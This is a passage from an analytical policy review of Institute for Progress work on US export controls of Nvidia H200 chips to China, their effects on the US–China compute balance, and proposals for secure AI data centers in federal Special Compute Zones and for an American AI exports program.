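Trump approved H200 sales in December anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in a January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would review applications case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half of what customers have received for use in the United States.

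In IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), Fist and his colleagues estimated how many chips that cap would allow. Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s, roughly 75 percent of them for use in the US, and half of that US share is 787,500. After allowing for AMD's chips and gaps in the sales data, they arrived at about a million chips, which they described as about four times the computing power China could produce in 2026. That estimate fits the lowest forecast for Huawei, but a million H200s equal about 264,000 B300s, only 1.6 times the 167,000 they had used in October.

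The report is mainly about supply diversion, in which orders for China take chips or production capacity away from American customers. The January rule forbids it but gives officials no method for detecting it. IFP tests chips in stock differently from new production, and counts a sale from stock as diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chips at the Chinese price. Public evidence of such demand was weak. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, although some Americans might have wanted the chips at the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly offered. IFP listed questions about prices and orders that BIS could ask exporters.

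New production is a diversion if it uses an input that American chips also need, if that input is scarce, and if American customers would otherwise have received the benefit. IFP thought all three conditions were almost certainly met in 2026. For example, the major HBM suppliers had sold out for the year, and demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers was three times what it could make.

The H200 uses six stacks of HBM and the B200 uses eight of the same type, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion FP8 calculations per second and an H200 does 1,979 trillion. For each H200 exported, the US would lose 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion calculations per second, or 1.7 times what China gains. This is a maximum, which applies only if the supply of this memory can't grow at all and every stack would otherwise have gone into a B200. But there is some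 direct evidence of a trade-off, because when Nvidia halted H200 production in early March 2026, it reportedly moved the capacity to its new Rubin chips.

Congress had tried to write similar protections into law. The GAIN AI Act, which included a fair-pricing provision for American buyers, failed in late 2025. The AI Overwatch Act also addresses diversion, but it would go further by temporarily banning sales of Blackwell chips, including the B30A.

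### Would sales slow Huawei down?

Critics of the controls often say that they strengthen the Chinese chip industry. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that barring Nvidia and AMD from selling in China leaves the market to Chinese chipmakers, while allowing sales funds American research and keeps Chinese AI companies dependent on American technology. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) likewise warns that cutting off China's supply of chips will push it to develop its own more effectively.

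IFP answers that Huawei is short of factories rather than customers. Huawei can already sell everything it makes, and Beijing will reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington does. This argument is convincing for 2026, when Huawei's output depends on equipment already in place, but less so over a decade, because reliable customers make it easier to finance new factories, and Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have a reason to fix Huawei's unreliable software. The Hopper report concedes that a complete ban could push the best Chinese developers to work on that software, but argues that this is happening anyway, and that Beijing's pressure on DeepSeek to use Huawei chips had already led to a failed training run.

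For the longer term, the IFP authors want to restrict what Huawei's suppliers can buy. They want the US and its allies to stop selling China any immersion lithography machines that can print advanced chips, including an older ASML model that most Chinese buyers could still get, and to police HBM sales more strictly. If these goods still reached China, the argument that American chips can't replace Chinese ones would weaken year by year.

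How much weight to give the longer term depends partly on how fast AI improves. In an article discussed by Brookings, Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, argue that if superintelligence is achievable, China could not quickly imitate it, so the US should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. In that case, an American lead in 2026 or 2027 is worth having even if it means a stronger Huawei in 2035.

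Other critics accept some sales but want a firm limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the real question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes allowing only chips that match the best ones widely available from Chinese companies, and argues that the 50 percent cap is too generous.

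IFP's figures partly support this middle position. Adding a million H200s to China's 167,000 B300-equivalents would leave the US with a lead of about 12 if American supply were unaffected, or about 7 with smuggling at the assumed rate. Either would be a large drop from 31, but still far from parity. The most alarming cases in both reports assume that Washington sets no limit on quantity and that Beijing lets its companies buy as much as they want.

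### What happened in 2026

Beijing did not do this. In October 2025, Adamson and colleagues expected Chinese import restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink because Huawei couldn't meet demand. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary published soon after Trump's decision was more accurate, noting that China might reject the H200 as it had rejected the H20.

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips by January. But in July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in the summer. Each company's American license covered up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach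 China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to use domestic chips for inference. 200,000 H200s are equivalent to about 53,000 B300s, a fifth of the amount IFP assumed would be smuggled. On IFP's figures, if China imported that many, the American lead in chips made in 2026 would be about 23x without smuggling and 10x with it, much closer to the forecasts for a ban than to those for open sales.

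The same events support IFP's claim about the shortage. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The price probably would not have tripled if domestic chips had been good and plentiful enough to replace it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion.

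IFP's forecast for Huawei is harder to check because it came from models of factory capacity rather than counts of finished chips. According to James's headline, domestic chips are cornering the Chinese market, but they could do that without greatly increasing output because so few Nvidia chips were getting in.

### Rented chips and the dispute over Nvidia

IFP's ratio does not count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as part of China's total. A Blackwell in Thailand counts toward America's partners even if a Chinese developer is using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is, but this did not stop such companies from renting chips.

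*New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026) covers a rule on this kind of remote access that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect three days later and requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that is right, the rule could matter more in the short run than the argument over the H200.

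On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, so either most of the reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were not included in that quarter's sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent.

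Kress had just replaced Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales and resigned the week before amid allegations about his personal conduct. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also created a board committee to oversee export controls and national security, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The following Sunday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government wanted to know who at Nvidia had known about possible compliance failures. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, wanted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to answer questions before Congress about the department's enforcement of its rules. Chinese experts interviewed for *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, called the controversy a pretext for controls that Washington already wanted.

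## Building secure AI data centers in the United States

Export controls affect how many chips American companies can get, but the companies also need data centers to run them. IFP began a series on this problem in June 2024. The overview, *Compute in America* (2024), proposed building AI data centers in the United States, powering them with new energy technologies, and developing better security for the models inside them. Brian Potter wrote the first paper, on the engineering of data centers. Fist and Arnab Datta, who also works at the policy group Employ America, wrote the other two.

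### Five gigawatts for one cluster

Fist and Datta forecast in IFP's *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (October 2024) that by 2030 the largest training clusters would each need about 5 gigawatts (GW) of power. A cluster is a group of computers that work on the same job, and it can span several sites. A 5 GW cluster would need about 167 times as much power as OpenAI's GPT-4 training cluster, which reportedly drew about 30 megawatts, as much as 25,000 American homes.

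Fist and Datta started from the computation used in the largest training runs, which had grown about fivefold a year. A developer can absorb some of this growth without a bigger cluster, by training for longer or keeping the chips busier. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but its cluster was only six times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and used 33 percent of the chips' capacity instead of 20. These methods can't absorb much more growth. Perfect use of the chips would reduce the required speed by a factor of 2.5. Longer runs would reduce it by another factor of 4.4 at most, since a developer whose run takes more than about 14 months would do better to wait for new hardware. The combined reduction is a factor of 11, and at fivefold annual growth, computation increases by that much in 18 months.

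The forecast agrees with industry plans at the time, including a 5 GW supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wanted to have by 2028. The number of chips is less certain. The paper pairs 5 GW with about a million chips, or 5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment, while Nvidia's B200 draws at most 1 kilowatt. Either chips in 2030 will need far more power, or the cluster will have several million of them.

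The paper's national comparison is weaker than its forecast for a single cluster. Fist and Datta estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need 130 GW more power by 2030, while American generating capacity would grow by only 30 GW, and concluded that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad. They also cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of just 20 GW. Their own 130 GW figure assumes that chip production grows by 50 percent a year from 4.8 million in 2023. They put production in 2030 at about 40 million chips, but seven years of that growth would bring it to 82 million. The forecast for a single cluster doesn't depend on these numbers.

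### What delays construction

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. In *A Policy Playbook*, the February 2025 IFP paper that closed the series, Fist and Datta estimate the capital cost of a data center at $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for that chip costs $552 a year, about 5 percent of the annual capital cost. Owners therefore want to run their chips around the clock and care more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply.

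The United States was adding about 5 GW of generation a year, compared with China's average of 50 GW since 2010. Much of the new American capacity was solar and wind, which can't supply a data center around the clock without large batteries. A company can build an efficient gas plant in as little as three years, but GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Nuclear plants take longer to build, and the most recent one, Vogtle in Georgia, was seven years late and $17 billion over budget.

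Fist and Datta are most hopeful about advanced geothermal energy, which uses drilling techniques from the oil and gas industry to reach hot rock. One injection well and two production wells can generate about 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells. Drillers had completed far more wells than that in each major American shale region over the previous five years. But nobody had yet shown that the technology works at this scale, and Google's pioneering project in Nevada supplied only 3.5 megawatts.

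New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. Nearly 12,000 energy projects were in the queue in 2024, including 1,570 GW of generation, more than the capacity of all existing American power plants. Developers usually withdraw more than 70 percent of such projects because of the long waits and the cost of transmission. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and much of that time goes to permits. One proposed line from Kansas to Indiana needs the approval of 1,700 landowners. Utilities added about 4,000 miles of lines in 2013 but only about 500 a decade later. Electrical transformers took one to two years to arrive, two to four times as long as in 2019. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years for data centers in Northern Virginia.

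Fist and Datta propose generating power on site, or "behind the meter", starting with gas and moving to geothermal and small nuclear reactors. On-site power has become expensive. S&P Global put its full cost at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour in June 2026, at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power. At that price, the electricity for one H100 would cost about $1,000 a year, or 9 percent of the chip's annual capital cost. Leaving the chip idle for a month wastes about $940, so a company that can't get a grid connection still has good reason to pay for on-site power.

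### Special Compute Zones

Fist and Datta mainly propose that the federal government set up Special Compute Zones, regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. A new "AI data center czar" would coordinate the work. The Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior and the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, would look for suitable land. Federal land is attractive because local governments have little control over it. Other candidates are areas with nuclear plants, good geothermal resources or coal plants that are about to close. Owners planned to retire 74 coal plants, with 35 GW of capacity, by the end of 2029.

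Building on federal land, however, triggers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires an environmental analysis before any major federal action. Fist and Datta want agencies to use categorical exclusions more, which exempt activities with little environmental effect and can shorten a review from years or months to weeks. The Energy Department could then release loan money for a reactor's design, test drilling and early orders of parts before the full review ends. Developers now pay for these themselves and lose the money if the project is never approved.

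Fist and Datta would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. Under Title I, the government could make suppliers fill data center orders for turbines and transformers before other orders. This wouldn't produce more turbines, so other customers would wait longer. Title III allows loans and purchase agreements "without regard to the limitations of existing law". They think this might let officials waive NEPA reviews for some projects and override state and local zoning. They acknowledge that it would break with current practice.

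### Why the zones come with security duties

In return for this help, data center operators and the AI companies that use the clusters would have to protect model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Training a leading model is expensive, but a thief who copies the weights can run it for relatively little. In 2023, a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system, and in 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for two Chinese companies.

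Fist and Datta call AI companies' weak security a market failure. The whole country would suffer if China stole a powerful model, but a company that invests in strong security bears the full cost and may fall behind its rivals. IFP made the same argument in its March 2025 submission for the administration's AI Action Plan and put the zones first among its 12 recommendations. Getting power sooner is valuable enough to developers that the government can ask for security in exchange.

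The October 2024 paper borrows a scale of five security levels from the research organization RAND. Level 1 stops amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend, and level 5 might stop a top state agency spending $1 billion on one operation. Fist and Datta propose level 4 for the next generation of clusters, enough to withstand the routine operations of the most capable states. Operators would have to meet existing federal standards, such as those for defense contractors and for cloud services that hold sensitive government data. Because these standards don't fully cover AI data centers, intelligence agencies would also test the sites with simulated attacks, screen staff and help track shipments of equipment.

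The exchange works only for companies that need the government's help. xAI started a data center in Tennessee with about 14 modular gas turbines. A company that can get power this way could avoid the security requirements by building outside the zones. The requirements would then apply mainly to slower companies, and the competitive pressure that Fist and Datta describe would remain.

### What the government adopted

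President Biden issued his executive order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, less than three months after Fist and Datta first suggested the zones. It offered federal land for AI data centers, required new clean power to match their demand and set some security requirements. The official who led the work said in ChinaTalk's interview *Energy* that the order was meant to make gigawatt-scale training clusters possible. White House officials had discussed permitting help and a task force with AI companies before the October paper came out, so they may have reached the same ideas independently.

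Fist and Datta thought the order did too little about permits, turbine shortages and security. They also objected to the clean-power rule because gas would have to supply much of the power at first. In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 possible sites and asked companies for information about building on them. Fist (2025) told the House science committee that month that the department was creating what IFP had called Special Compute Zones. He asked it to add categorical exclusions and security requirements to protect against attacks by states, and to build prototypes of highly secure AI data centers. He noted that existing classified centers aren't built for the performance and scale AI needs.

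The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and July 2025 executive orders asked agencies with "significant land portfolios" to find sites for data centers, according to *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land* (Marshall, 2025). The administration also dropped the clean-energy rules and shortened reviews, as RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects* reports. IFP had asked for both changes, but others had made the same or similar requests. Anthropic, for example, proposed speeding up NEPA reviews and leasing federal land to avoid state and local zoning. The administration's support for natural gas is also enough to explain why it dropped the clean-energy rules.

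The Energy Department chose four sites that month, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. By the end of July 2026 it had named developers for two of them:

| Site | Planned data center | Planned power | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Brookfield chosen as developer; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | 2 GW, from gas at first and nuclear later | Amentum chosen to negotiate a lease |

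The Kentucky figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), and the South Carolina figures come from World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). In March 2026, the department also announced a project like Paducah's at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

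None of these was an operating data center. Paducah would have little more than a third of the power Fist and Datta wanted for one cluster, and would have it a year after their target date. Neither of the two July announcements contains a requirement to protect model weights. The government has adopted much of what Fist and Datta wanted on land and permits, but these projects show little sign of the security they wanted in return. IFP was still calling for a "speed-for-security bargain" in June 2026.

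### Objections to the zones

Critics of faster permitting worry that officials will approve projects without understanding the damage. Fist and Datta answer that NEPA only sets a procedure, and that a project excluded from detailed NEPA review still has to obey laws such as the Clean Water Act. This is a good defense of skipping a long review for design work or test drilling. It doesn't cover their more aggressive suggestions, which include a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. They also suggest classifying some environmental documents, partly to make it harder for opponents to sue.

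Residents also fear higher electricity bills. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, finds no evidence that data centers have so far been a major cause of higher household rates, but it wants them to pay for their own power and grid connections. The zones' on-site plants would help with this. Paducah's gas plant would have 0.2 GW more capacity than the data center, and the developers plan to send the excess to the regional grid. That leaves little margin if part of the plant is out of service, and batteries can cover a shortfall only for a limited time. As of July, the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator.

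Local consent is a harder problem, because Fist and Datta recommend federal land partly for its lack of local control. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes overcoming local opposition as one of the administration's aims too. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* argues that such zones aren't accountable to local communities and rarely benefit them. It mainly opposes tax breaks, which aren't part of Fist and Datta's plan, but its point about accountability also applies to their plan. Paducah's $100 billion project should create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, reported strong support from state and local officials.

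The growing local opposition that SEJ describes makes federal land more valuable to developers, but it also raises the chance that a zone would go ahead against the wishes of nearby residents. Fist and Datta propose a way to limit legal challenges but don't explain how to win those residents' consent.

Faster construction could also speed up AI development. Fist and Datta argue that companies will build these data centers somewhere, and that the United States can oversee and protect them better at home than in the Gulf states. That is a reason to prefer American sites to foreign ones, but it doesn't address the total amount of computing power. If electricity is what limits computing power, as CSIS believes, new American sites would add to the world's supply and AI would advance faster. By August 2026, Fist and colleagues saw empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research,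 but still recommended faster construction, along with preparations for a possible slowdown. A larger lead would give the United States more room to slow down, but its government would have to choose to do so.

### Selling American AI abroad

IFP doesn't want every data center to be in the United States. Training can happen wherever there is power, but inference works better close to customers, many of whom are overseas. A July 2025 executive order created a program to promote exports of American AI, and IFP gave advice on it in *America's AI Exports Program* (2026), which is listed on Fist's publication page.

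The report recommends selling cloud services run by American companies rather than the chips themselves, especially in countries that are not close allies. An American operator can check who its customers are and cut them off if necessary. Customers who worry about foreign control could get a data center in their own country, with chips that keep data private during processing, and tools for testing American models themselves. Smaller customers could buy a single box of hardware and software. IFP points to a 1 GW project in Kenya, announced in May 2024, where construction had reportedly not begun 16 months later, partly because there was too little demand.

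Packages that give a foreign country direct access to large amounts of computing power would come with security conditions. Sellers would submit security plans, keep records of where the chips are, restrict resale, report changes of ownership and allow BIS inspections. In places with a high risk of smuggling, IFP would add location checks and stricter cybersecurity. Small shipments would face few restrictions.

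Money for the program is limited. The two federal agencies likely to finance it have about $305 billion for all their projects over six years, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. IFP therefore proposes focusing the program on nine countries where American and Chinese companies compete, including Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. It suggests Thailand as an early, smaller partner. Customer checks would have to be strict there because Moonshot AI allegedly used a Thai cloud service.

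The Department of Commerce (2026) asked for proposals on 16 March, two weeks after IFP's report came out. It invited groups of companies led by American industry, although IFP had advised letting American companies apply alone. Just Security criticized the call because it named no target countries and did not define "national interest", the main test for choosing proposals.
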